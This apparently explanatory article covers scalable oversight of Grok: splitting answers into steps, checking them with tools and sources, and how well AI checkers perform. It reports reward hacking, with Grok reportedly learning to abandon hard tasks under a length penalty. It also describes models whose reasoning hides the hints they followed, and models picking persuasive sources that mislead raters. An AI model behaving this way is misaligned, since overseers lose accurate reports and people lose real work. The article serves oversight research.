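# Scalable oversight of Grok with tools: checking its code and reasoning against sources, tests and human judgement

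## What xAI proposed and what the terms mean

xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, develops Grok, a family of large language models: programs that write text and code by predicting one small piece, or token, after another. When the company introduced the first Grok on 3 November 2023, it also listed five research directions, and at the head of the list stood "scalable oversight with tool assistance". Scalable oversight is the general name for methods of judging AI output reliably when it is too long, too hard or too plentiful for unaided people to judge. Tool assistance means that search engines, test runners and similar programs do part of the work.

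xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) covers this idea in four sentences. xAI wrote that human feedback is essential, but that people struggle to give consistent and accurate feedback on "lengthy code or complex reasoning steps". It proposed that AI help by looking up references from different sources, verifying intermediate steps with external tools, and asking a person when necessary. The aim was to make the best use of its AI tutors' time. "AI tutors" is xAI's name for the people it pays to write, rate and correct training material for Grok.

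The same announcement includes an example of the older way of judging. xAI's staff could not rule out that the usual public benchmarks had leaked into Grok's training data, so they marked by hand five models' answers to the Hungarian national high school mathematics finals of May 2023. Grok-1 got 59% and OpenAI's GPT-4 got 68%. A few people with a marking scheme can mark five models' answers to one exam, but not the far larger volume of output that a model produces in training, much of which has no marking scheme.

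Press reports suggest that the tutors' time has also become scarcer. Engadget, citing Business Insider, reported in *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* that the company laid off at least 500 members of its data annotation team, then its largest team, in September 2025. It cut generalist tutors and began hiring specialists. Specialists can judge harder material, but it costs more to have them confirm something that a search engine could have confirmed.

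### How a judgement ends up in the model

Developers train a model like Grok in phases. In pretraining, they train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well. The result is a base model, which companies often reuse across several releases, as Deutscher explained in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). A base model continues a text competently, but it doesn't reliably answer questions, admit ignorance or write code that runs. Developers try to instil those habits in the later phases, together called post-training.

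Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people or other models write tasks with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, often many times, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward signal. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If x is a task, y an output and r(x, y) the score, the goal is to find weights that maximize the average of r over the outputs the model produces. Many developers add a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Apart from that term, a quality of an output influences training only if it affects r.

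A program can sometimes score a model's output, for instance by comparing its answer to a sum with the known answer. Much other scoring depends on human judgement. Tutors rate outputs or choose the better of two, and developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those verdicts, because people could not score every attempt by hand. For Grok-1, xAI used feedback from humans and from early versions of Grok-0, its prototype.

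Suppose a tutor compares two functions that average a list of numbers. One is neat and well commented but crashes when the list is empty. The other is plain but handles the empty list. The tutor reads quickly and prefers the neat one. The training process receives only the verdict, not the tutor's intention, so the model becomes a little more likely to write neat, well-commented code that crashes on empty lists.

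One such mistake among thousands does little harm. Random mistakes partly cancel out, and their main effect is to slow the model's learning. But if all the tutors overlook the same kind of fault, their mistakes don't cancel out, and more feedback teaches the model that fault more thoroughly. "Consistent" and "accurate" in xAI's statement are therefore separate requirements. Tutors can all agree and still be wrong, so agreement among raters, a popular measure of feedback quality, cannot by itself show that the feedback is right.

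Grok apparently learned the wrong thing from a training score recently, although no tutor's verdict was to blame. Musk had promised Grok 4.7 for 12 September 2026 and then postponed it. *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), gave as a possible reason that reinforcement learning had penalised long responses too heavily, and the model had come to abandon hard tasks early and check its own work carelessly. Whoever set the penalty presumably wanted concise answers, but the easiest way to keep an answer to a hard problem short is to give up. The report is brief and hedged, so it is weak evidence about Grok 4.7 itself, but it describes a general problem. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing what the score's designers wanted to measure.

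xAI's list of research directions shows that the company had this danger in view. Under the heading of adversarial robustness, xAI noted that optimisers easily exploit weaknesses in AI systems during training, and it named reward models and monitoring systems among the things it wanted to harden. Better oversight reduces the number of wrong verdicts that enter the score. Robustness work tries to limit what a model can gain from the wrong verdicts that remain.

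### Where the idea comes from, and what it assumes

The term "scalable oversight" predates Grok, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, made it one of five practical research problems. The paper asks how to make a learning system respect the parts of its objective that take too many resources to evaluate often during training. Its running example is a cleaning robot that should throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone. If the robot asked its owner about every object, the owner would soon stop answering. In the formal version, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the system observes its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but must still do well on all of them.

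"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is mainly concerned with how much human time oversight takes. In its example, the robot's owner would have no trouble recognising a phone. xAI's statement shares that concern, in its remark about tutors' time, and adds the concern that a tutor might misjudge a long chain of reasoning even with plenty of time. Choosing carefully which outputs a person checks may be enough when time is the only problem, but when an output is hard to judge, the person needs help checking it.

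Both remedies assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Sometimes this is plainly true. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but only seconds to confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051. Running a program to see whether it sorts a list is also quick, but reading a thousand lines of somebody else's code to find one mishandled case can take longer than writing them did. One fault is enough to reject an answer, but accepting it means being satisfied that it has no serious faults, and a search that finds none may have been a poor search.

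Tools widen the range of cases in which the assumption holds, because they let people observe a result instead of making a difficult judgement. But somebody has to choose the right test or source, and that can be as hard as answering the original question. An AI helper whose training resembles Grok's may also make mistakes on the same items as Grok (correlated errors), in which case checking will feel easier without being more accurate. How far the assumption holds for a whole answer depends on how much of it someone can check easily, which varies a great deal between, say, a tax calculation and a business plan.

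### Using tools to answer and using tools to check

xAI's 2023 proposal is about tools for the overseer, meaning the person, or the person with AI help, who decides whether to accept an output. Since Grok 4, released in July 2025, the model has decided for itself when to browse the web or search posts on X, an ability it acquired in training, according to Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*. This doesn't show that the 2023 proposal has been carried out, because Grok uses these tools to produce its answers, not to help an overseer check them.

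Grok can use a search engine to answer a question, and an overseer can use the same search engine to check the answer. Suppose someone asks Grok when a law came into force, and Grok repeats the wrong year from a page it found. An overseer who opens the same page may well accept the answer, because the page supports it, but one who consults the official gazette will find the error. Consulting the gazette is useful only because it does not depend on how Grok reached its answer. As early as 2023, xAI acknowledged that Grok could state falsehoods despite its search tools, and in the model card for Grok-1, a short technical description, xAI called it crucial that humans review the model's work.

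Some newer products fall in between. Deutscher described Grok Bot, a system that lets Grok 4.7 divide complex work among several AI agents, which can check one another's output for accuracy. In July 2026 SpaceXSI, as the developer now calls itself, announced workflows for its coding product that spread a task over hundreds of parallel agents and verify the results before reporting back. Such checks may well improve the answer the user sees, but they remain part of producing it unless an overseer sees the verdicts or a training score depends on them. If the agents all run on the same model, they may also make the same mistakes and fail to catch them.

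### The loop

A fuller version of the proposal has five operations: split, check, escalate, feed back and measure. To see how they fit together, suppose a user asks Grok to write and briefly explain a script that downloads a country's inflation figures and computes the average annual rate over ten years. Grok returns 300 lines of code and two paragraphs of text.

The overseer first splits the answer into steps, which are the smallest parts that can be right or wrong by themselves. One step is the factual claim that the figures come from the national statistics office, and another is the average, which is a result from code. The text may also contain an inference, such as that inflation fell because interest rates rose. Whether the explanation suits a beginner is a judgement.

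A checker is an AI model that examines another model's output on the overseer's behalf. It can look up the statistics office's own table, run the script, and have a separate program recompute the average. The search engine and the program are tools in the strict sense, because their results do not depend on any model's judgement. A check can fail by passing a wrong step (a false acceptance) or by flagging a correct one (a false alarm). A stricter checker lets fewer errors through, but it usually also sends more sound work to the tutors, whose time the scheme is supposed to save.

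Automatic checks won't be able to settle some steps, probably including the claim about interest rates. The checker escalates these steps, meaning it passes them to a person. Verdicts from both tools and people then go back into training as part of the reward signal or as corrected examples. Someone also has to measure how well this works by taking a sample of answers that experts have already judged correct or incorrect by slower means, and comparing how often the same overseers misjudge them with and without help.

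xAI's four sentences cover the middle of this loop. References and external tools do the checking, and the request for human feedback "when necessary" is escalation, although the company gave no rule for when it becomes necessary. The phrase "intermediate steps" presupposes some way of splitting an answer. Measurement does not come up at all, and this is the most serious gap, since without it nobody can tell assistance that makes tutors more accurate from assistance that only makes them faster and more confident.

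### The developer's names and the current Grok

xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are the same developer, which has changed its name twice since the announcement. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, and the unit became known as SpaceXAI. On 4 October Musk told a user on X that it would become SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company's news index now uses the new name even in summaries of posts from May 2026, while some of the press still used xAI in November.

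xAI's latest generally available text model is Grok 4.7, released on 21 September 2026. Deutscher reported that it has a new base model, and that during reinforcement learning it was given harder tasks than its predecessor and worked on them for longer. Longer tasks tend to give an overseer more to examine, so the difficulty xAI described in 2023 has probably grown.

Grok 4.8 was still in limited testing in early December. IT之家 reported in mid-September that the model would begin reinforcement learning that week, but Musk did not say it had entered that phase until 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He said this followed extensive revisions to the fine-tuning examples and that some Bot users would get access within days. By the end of November, xAI had still not published a model ID, price or release date,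 according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026). A teaser image then prompted speculation about a launch on 9 December, but on 6 December Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) treated that date as a rumour that xAI had not confirmed.

It is not publicly known whether xAI built the system it sketched in 2023. The index of SpaceXSI lists its posts from November 2023 to mid-October 2026, mostly on models, products, partnerships and funding, and none of the summaries describes such a system. No paper by the developer describing one has come to light either. The system may still exist, since AI companies keep much of their training machinery private. But the public evidence on how to carry out each operation, and on how well it works, comes mostly from other groups' research on other models.

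## Splitting an answer into steps that can be checked

An overseer can seldom accept or reject a long answer from Grok as a whole, because its parts call for different checks. Take an invented case. A city's transport department asks Grok whether an electric bus is cheaper than a diesel one. Grok looks up prices, writes a 300-line script that estimates energy use from the city's route records, and concludes that the diesel bus is slightly cheaper. Its answer contains 12 steps:

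| Step | Claim | Rests on steps | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An electric bus costs 450,000 | none | source |
| 2 | A comparable diesel bus costs 350,000 | none | source |
| 3 | Electricity costs 0.25 per kilowatt-hour | none | source |
| 4 | Diesel fuel costs 1.50 per litre | none | source |
| 5 | The city discounts future savings at 4% a year | none | source |
| 6 | A bus on these routes covers 60,000 km a year | none | execution |
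| 7 | An electric bus would use 80,000 kilowatt-hours a year | 6 | execution |
| 8 | A diesel bus would use 20,000 litres a year | 6 | execution |
| 9 | The electric bus costs 100,000 more to buy | 1, 2 | formal |
| 10 | It saves 10,000 a year in energy | 3, 4, 7, 8 | formal |
| 11 | A bus lasts 12 years | none | judgement |
| 12 | The savings are worth about 93,900 today, 6,100 less than the extra price | 5, 9, 10, 11 | formal |

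In step 12, discounting means treating later money as worth less. At 4%, the calculation divides each saving by 1.04 once for every year the city waits for it. Without discounting, twelve savings of 10,000 would add up to 120,000, and the electric bus would look cheaper.

### From text to list

An AI model working for the overseer usually makes such a list. It cuts the text wherever a new claim begins, then rewrites each piece so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "It saves 10,000 a year" becomes "On this city's routes, an electric bus costs 10,000 a year less to power than a diesel bus." Without the rewriting, a checker would have to guess what "it" is and what the saving covers.

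The model also records which other steps each step relies on. This record can reveal some errors before anyone checks the facts. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates reasoning into something close to a program. Ordinary code then rejects any step that relies on a claim not yet established, which rules out circular arguments.

The links also let a checker compare what one step established with what a later step takes from it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an AI's solution to an olympiad problem. The solution showed early on that a certain set of numbers cannot contain both d and −d, but later used this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The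 mistake is easy to miss when the two statements are pages apart, but fairly obvious when they are side by side.

Each step is then labelled with the kind of check it needs. A published price list can confirm the cost of a bus, running and testing the script gives evidence about steps 6 to 8, and a program can recompute steps 9, 10 and 12 by fixed rules. No tool can settle how long the bus will last. Zhong and colleagues divide the work similarly, using code to recompute every calculation and a model to examine only the inferences that code cannot settle.

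Then the overseer has to decide where to begin. Barkallah and colleagues go through an argument from the bottom up, so that a checker can take the premises of each step as given. An overseer with little time should also ask which errors would change the conclusion. Recalculating with slightly different inputs shows this with little effort, whereas counting links does not show it. If the city's discount rate were 3% instead of 4%, the diesel bus would still be cheaper, by about 500. But if diesel fuel cost 1.54 a litre instead of 1.50, the yearly saving would rise to 10,800 and the electric bus would be cheaper. The electric bus would also be cheaper if buses lasted 14 years. The overseer should therefore check the fuel price and the bus's life before the discount rate.

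There is some evidence that the procedure helps. Zhong and colleagues had a Qwen model plan a robot's route through a grid. Its success rate rose from 60% to 89% when their system checked the reasoning and sent errors back for repair, up to five times. A simpler method, in which the model drafted its own verification questions, reached 70%. On puzzles about family relationships, which involve almost no calculation, both methods reached about 70%. These figures count correct final answers after repair, so they show only indirectly how many wrong steps the checks caught, but they suggest that splitting helps most when it exposes steps that a program can check.

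### How small error rates add up

If each of n steps is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them are right with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 2%, that probability is 78% for the 12-step bus answer and 36% for a 50-step answer. If checks catch 80% of the errors and somebody corrects them, the error rate falls to 0.4% per step, and the probability that all 50 steps are right rises to 82%.

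False alarms add up in the same way. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps will flag at least one step in 92% of flawless 50-step answers, and a person will have to look at each of those answers.

The assumption that errors in different steps are independent is mostly false. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) note in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that models trained to score steps often treat them as independent too, although the steps of an argument build on one another. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in 200 AI solutions to competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions right throughout. With about nine steps to a solution, errors scattered at random would have left fewer than one of the 72 intact, so the errors were clustered.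 This is partly because the graders also marked a step wrong if it followed from an earlier mistake.

So the formula probably underestimates how often a whole answer is right, given the average error rate, but it overestimates how well checking works. Two passes that each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96% if their misses were unrelated, but if both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. An average also doesn't show which errors are missed. A checker might catch every arithmetic error but never question the 12-year figure for the life of the bus.

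### How finely to cut

An overseer who treats the whole script as one step and finds it wrong still has 300 lines to search. Treating every line as a step creates many more links to record and many more chances of a false alarm, and most lines mean nothing on their own. A workable rule is to keep splitting until each piece needs only one kind of check, but to stop if another split would leave pieces that nobody could judge without looking at the ones around them. By this rule, the script's three outputs are steps, although checking them means examining the code.

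Barkallah and colleagues compared three ways of checking the *Hard2Verify* solutions. A model judged each original step alone, each original step with the whole solution in view, or self-contained modules that state their own premises. The modules gave the best balance between finding errors and avoiding false alarms. They also stayed short when the proofs got longer, which matters because models tend to do worse as their input grows.

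In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some AI-written solutions came in fragments and others in long paragraphs that combined several inferences, so they had a model divide the solutions into steps again before experts labelled any errors. The model also changed the content in under 1% of cases. A model that rewrites steps could do more damage. For example, it could correct a mistake without flagging it, and the overseer would then approve an argument that Grok never made. Barkallah and colleagues guard against this with an optional loop in which a model compares the rewritten version with the original and corrects the differences.

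### What the list leaves out

Checking each listed step can miss a step that Grok forgot. The bus answer leaves out a charger for the depot, which would make the electric bus more expensive, and maintenance, which might make it cheaper. Its conclusion could therefore be wrong even if all 12 steps are correct.

One remedy is to work out what an answer needs before reading it. In Zhong and colleagues' system, a model extracts the facts, constraints and goals from the question alone, because a model that has already read the answer may leave out a requirement that the answer violates. Compared with doing everything in one pass, this raised success on route planning from 88% to 95%. Success on competition mathematics rose from 87% to 90%, a difference of only one problem out of 30, and results on the family puzzles got slightly worse. For research problems, Barkallah and colleagues added a related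 check that the proof addresses the problem that was set and not an easier one.

Both precautions only catch omissions of things that the question mentions, and the transport department did not mention a charger. To catch an omission like that, the overseer can ask someone who runs buses, or a model that has not seen Grok's answer, to list the costs that a fair comparison needs. The overseer can then check whether the steps include them. Test makers have begun to include omissions. *MAMath-Bench* (2026), for example, plants missing steps in mathematical solutions, alongside wrong, redundant, repeated and swapped ones. But a missing step in a mathematical solution is easier to notice than a forgotten charger, because the next line usually doesn't follow from the one before.

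### Which text there is to check

The list of steps also depends on whether it comes from the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, the log of its tool use, or only the final answer.

For Grok 4.7, developers outside the company get the last three. According to xAI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page updated in November 2026, the programming interface returns summaries of the model's internal reasoning. It returns the reasoning itself only in encrypted form, which a developer can send back to Grok to continue a conversation. Access was wider for Grok 3 Mini, released in April 2025. Box's *xAI Grok 3 Mini Reasoning Beta* lists that model's raw thinking traces as accessible.

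The tool log lists every call that Grok attempted, with the search terms or other inputs. xAI's *Tool Usage Details* specifies that this includes failed calls, so an overseer could see, for instance, that Grok tried and failed to open a fuel supplier's page yet still gave a price. The interface leaves out what the tools returned unless the developer asks for it. xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests* gives the settings that add search sources and code output, and anyone checking steps 6 to 8 of the bus answer should turn on the code output.

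xAI's *Citations* distinguishes the list of all addresses Grok came across from the links it places in its text. A page can be on the list without having contributed to the answer, and Grok chooses where to place links, if it places any. Claim-by-claim fact checking is needed to establish whether a linked page supports the claim beside it.

It is not publicly known which of these texts xAI's tutors see. The company stores reasoning on its servers, so it could presumably show the tutors all of it.

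### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Even a model's full reasoning may omit what decided the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer key, to a multiple-choice question. When the model follows the hint, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

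*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reports those figures, extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, none of them Grok. Their acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These numbers are rough because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods of deciding this, applied to the same cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

An overseer who sees only the final answer can miss evidence that a hint influenced the model. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the wrong option that a hint pointed to. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the answer did not. This share ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. Both contained such words in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. The true gap between reasoning and answer may be smaller,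 because Young searched for keywords, including common ones like "source" and "pattern", and a long reasoning text is more likely than a short answer to contain them by chance.

None of this matters for most of the bus answer, because a fuel price or a sum is right or wrong however Grok arrived at it, but it does matter for judgements. Suppose the department's question mentioned that the mayor prefers diesel, and this led Grok to estimate a life of 12 years instead of 14. Grok would justify the figure by citing normal fleet practice, and every tool check would pass. Reading the steps more closely would not reveal the mayor's influence, but asking the question again without mentioning the mayor might.

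### How well models find the first wrong step

An AI checker can search a list of steps for the mistake. Researchers usually ask it for the first wrong step, because it is hard to say whether a later step that builds on a mistake is itself wrong. *FaithSieve* (2026) traces this form of test to a benchmark called BIG-Bench Mistake. The best-known version is ProcessBench. *NCV* (2025) describes it as a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions, from elementary word problems to olympiad level, in which experts marked where the errors are.

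The usual score is the harmonic mean of a, the share of flawed solutions in which the checker identifies the faulty step, and b, the share of sound solutions that it passes. The formula is 2ab/(a + b), multiplied here by 100. A checker that approves every solution scores 0 because a is 0.

ProcessBench has become fairly easy. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 80.1 and Gemini-3.8-flash 84.4 when allowed to reason at length. Scores fall sharply on harder material. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised checker, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 models tested on *Hard2Verify*, with 69.7. Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers failed there mainly by marking nearly every step correct.

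Scores are lower outside mathematics. On the scientific and logical problems of *LSR-Ben*, GPT-5.5 scored 58.9 and Gemini-3.8-flash 64.4, again with long reasoning. Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures, this time with long reasoning switched off. In solutions that contained an error, GPT-5.5 raised a false alarm at an earlier step 42% of the time and missed the error 18% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B raised fewer early false alarms (17%) but missed the error more often (57%). GPT-5.5 missed 43% of the computational errors but only 11% of the cases where a step contradicted facts given in the question. A calculator would have caught most of the computational errors, which is a good reason to send calculations to a program even when a capable model is available to read them.

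Finding the first error is also a limited goal. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvancedMathBench* that the first error in a proof is often an easily repaired slip in notation, while the fatal one comes later. They had experts mark both kinds of error in 888 AI-written proofs at university level, and required checkers to give the right reason for rejecting a proof. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score, 65.1. It passed 78% of the valid proofs and rejected 56% of the invalid ones for the right reason. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 94% of the valid proofs and rejected 35% of the invalid ones for the right reason. The rejection rate matters more to an overseer who relies on the checker to stop bad work.

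Repeated checking helps up to a point. Barkallah and colleagues ran their checker eight times on 100 research papers whose authors had later admitted an error, and pooled the objections from all the runs. The checker still missed about 40% of the known errors. If checks caught 60% of errors instead of 80%, the chance that no error goes uncaught in 50 steps would fall from 82% to 67%.

Grok increasingly works as an agent, and an agent's record of actions can be much longer than a proof. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or hundreds of steps in which one early decision caused the failure, and considers it prohibitively expensive to trace such failures by hand. Models often miss the decisive step too. *FALAT* (2026) reports that the best single model identified it in 38.8% of failed runs by automatically generated agent systems and 18.9%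 of those by hand-built ones. A method that followed the dependencies between steps raised this to 46.0% and 29.1%. When this method missed the exact step, it usually picked one close by, which still saves a lot of time for a person who has to read the log. Test data is still scarce. Who&When, a benchmark for this task, has only 184 failed runs, according to *DeFA* (2026).

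## Checking factual claims against sources

Five of the twelve steps in the bus answer are factual claims that a source could settle. The fuel price needs the most care, because a small error in it could reverse the conclusion. Looking up the price involves several decisions, and a checker can get any of them wrong.

### From a claim to a verdict

The checker first has to settle what the claim means. "Diesel costs 1.50 per litre" could refer to the pump price or to what the city pays under a bulk contract, with or without tax. The calculation depends on what the city pays now, so the checker needs to verify that price.

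A useful search query would bring up the right figure even if Grok's were wrong. A search for "diesel 1.50 per litre" will mostly return pages that contain that number, whatever the true price is, while a search for "city bus depot diesel contract price 2026" could return any number. The checker can also search directly for contrary evidence, such as recent price rises.

It then opens the pages, because the short extracts in search results often omit a date or a condition. For each page it asks who first published the information, how they could know it, when they wrote, and whether they gain from a particular answer. Only then does it compare the passage with the claim. The two have to match in subject, place, period and unit, and the passage has to be as definite as the claim. Here are four passages that a checker might find:

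| Passage | Verdict on "The city pays 1.50 a litre" |
|---|---|
| The city's current fuel contract sets a price of 1.50 | Supported |
| The city's current fuel contract sets a price of 1.54 | Contradicted |
| The national average pump price is 1.50, including tax | Not found, because this is a different price |
| An anonymous forum user thinks that bus companies pay about 1.50 | Not found, because nothing suggests the user would know |

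A checker should not mark a claim as false just because a search finds no evidence either way. Suppose that 10% of Grok's claims are false, and that a search finds support for 80% of the true claims and evidence against half of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the search will leave 180 true claims and 50 false ones unsettled. A checker that marked all 230 as false would be wrong about 78% of them. If Grok were trained on those verdicts, it would learn to avoid true statements that are hard to look up.

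Failing to find evidence for a claim suggests that it is false when the search would almost certainly have found support for a true one. If the search finds support for 99% of 900 true claims, as it might for the dates of national laws, only 9 true claims remain unsettled alongside the 50 false ones, so "not found" is a strong warning that a claim is false. The checker should therefore report where it looked as well as what it concluded.

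Some claims don't fit the verdicts "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims examined by 50 fact-checking organisations, adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. This label suits a claim that is literally true but omits information that would change a reader's mind.

### Automated fact checking, from WebGPT to SAFE and after

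OpenAI tried something close to xAI's proposal two years before xAI made it. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and collect passages to support its answers, so that human raters could judge the answers without doing the research themselves. The questions came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task 56% of the time, and to the forum's top-voted answers 69% of the time.

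Nakano and colleagues also warned that a more capable model might pick sources that raters would find convincing, even if the evidence as a whole pointed the other way. An overseer who reads only the passages the model collected cannot detect this, which is the main reason for a checker to run its own searches.

*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that had to quote its evidence word for word. Raters found its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of questions typed into Google and 67% of a set from Explain Like I'm Five. When the model could decline the third of the questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. But GopherCite could also answer that drinking Red Bull gives you wings and accurately quote the advertising slogan as evidence.

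Both projects judged whole answers, while *FActScore* (2023), by Min, Krishna and colleagues, splits a text into short claims and measures the share supported by a chosen source, in this case Wikipedia. In biographies, human checkers found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims. Even with a search engine, Perplexity reached only 71%. An automated version of the method came within two percentage points of the human scores.

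*Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks claims using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A model splits an answer into self-contained claims, discards those irrelevant to the question, and searches several times before judging each remaining claim. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE agreed with paid human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 and with the annotators in 19. SAFE cost 19 cents per answer, compared with 4 dollars for the annotators.

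If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the annotators about 77%. Both figures are upper limits, since SAFE and the annotators could agree and both be wrong. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the annotators, who worked from Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web.

Wei and colleagues also addressed a weakness of FActScore: a model can get a perfect score by making very few claims. Their measure is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of claims that are supported, and recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target K and capped at 1. With K set to 64, an answer with five claims, all supported, scores 0.14, while an answer with 60 supported claims out of 66 scores 0.92. The target is somewhat arbitrary, because some questions need only five facts.

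FActScore and SAFE both label relevant claims as either supported or not supported, so a true claim too obscure for the sources to confirm gets the same label as a fabricated one. This may do little harm when the labels are used to rank models, but it matters a great deal when they are used to decide whether to correct a particular sentence.

Much of the work since SAFE has aimed to make such checks cheaper or faster. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lets the model decide after each search whether it has enough evidence. This cut the cost of running models by a factor of 7.6 and of searching by 16.5, with slightly better accuracy than earlier systems. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to extract and check all the claims in an answer at once. The model ran 6.6 times faster than the method it imitated, and its scores for individual answers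 correlated with that method's at 0.80. The correlation measures agreement with another automated checker, so it doesn't show how often the small model is right.

Fact-checking systems score lower when they must also produce adequate evidence for their verdicts. In the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, the winning system gave the right verdict with adequate evidence for 33% of claims. Entrants had to use models with publicly available weights, run them on a single graphics card, and average no more than a minute per claim. Current models without those limits would presumably do much better.

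X users already use Grok as a fact checker by tagging it under a post and asking whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *"@Grok Is This True?"*, compared its replies with professional verdicts on 100 posts. The Grok account on X agreed with the professionals 55% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 64% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through the API did better than the account on X. The sample is small and the models are now old, but the 64% suggests that professional verdicts are an uncertain standard for contested claims.

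### What the developer has published about Grok

The main public figures on how often Grok makes unsupported claims come from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). In the company's internal test, a model gives a single response to a question that asks for information, and a separate grader flags statements that retrieved or known facts don't support. The hallucination rate was 0.98% for Grok 4.5, 1.7% for Grok 4.6, 1.1% for GPT-5.5 and 3.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.6 therefore did worse than both its predecessor and GPT-5.5. SpaceXAI did not explain the increase from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6.

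Neither card gives the number of questions, so it is hard to tell whether Grok really got worse. If the rate is a share of responses and each model answered 1,000 questions, the test found about 10 bad responses from one model and 17 from the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. With 10,000 questions, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

It is also unclear whether the percentage counts responses or individual statements. If it counts statements, and errors are independent, a report with 50 factual statements would have a 39% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement at Grok 4.5's rate and a 58% chance at Grok 4.6's. If it counts responses, readers can infer little from the test about long reports, because nobody outside the company knows how long the responses were.

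At rates this low, the grader's mistakes can substantially distort the measured rate. If t is the true rate, s the share of unsupported statements that the grader catches and f the share of sound statements that it flags by mistake, the measured rate is st + f(1 − t). If s is 80% and f is 0.5%, a measured rate of 0.98% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.6%, and just over half of the flagged statements are false alarms. If the grader instead raised fewer false alarms and missed more errors, the true rate could be higher than the measured one. SpaceXAI has published neither s nor f. It is also unclear whether "unsupported" includes true statements for which the grader found no source.

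A test of single responses leaves out much of what people now use Grok for. In a long task, Grok may pick up a wrong figure early, write it into a file and rely on it for hours. In a conversation, a user may press it to change a correct answer. The test as described also doesn't measure what a response omits, or whether the linked pages support the sentences that cite them. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the developer chose the questions and the grader. Those choices don't necessarily make the results self-serving, and SpaceXAI published an unflattering one in August.

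There is no comparable figure for the current model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) says the model checks its own work more carefully than Grok 4.6, but gives no hallucination rate.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has independent results for an older version of Grok. Its AA-Omniscience test asks models factual questions without web access. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it measures how often a model guesses when it should admit ignorance. In a spring 2026 snapshot, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranked a version of Grok 4.20 first, with a rate of 17%. This figure isn't comparable with SpaceXAI's 0.98% because the denominators are different.

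A model can also have a low rate on this test without knowing much. In a later version of the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model judging by its name, came third with 8%, probably because it declined to answer most of the questions it couldn't answer. That is good behaviour, but a checker also needs to know the relevant facts or be able to find them.

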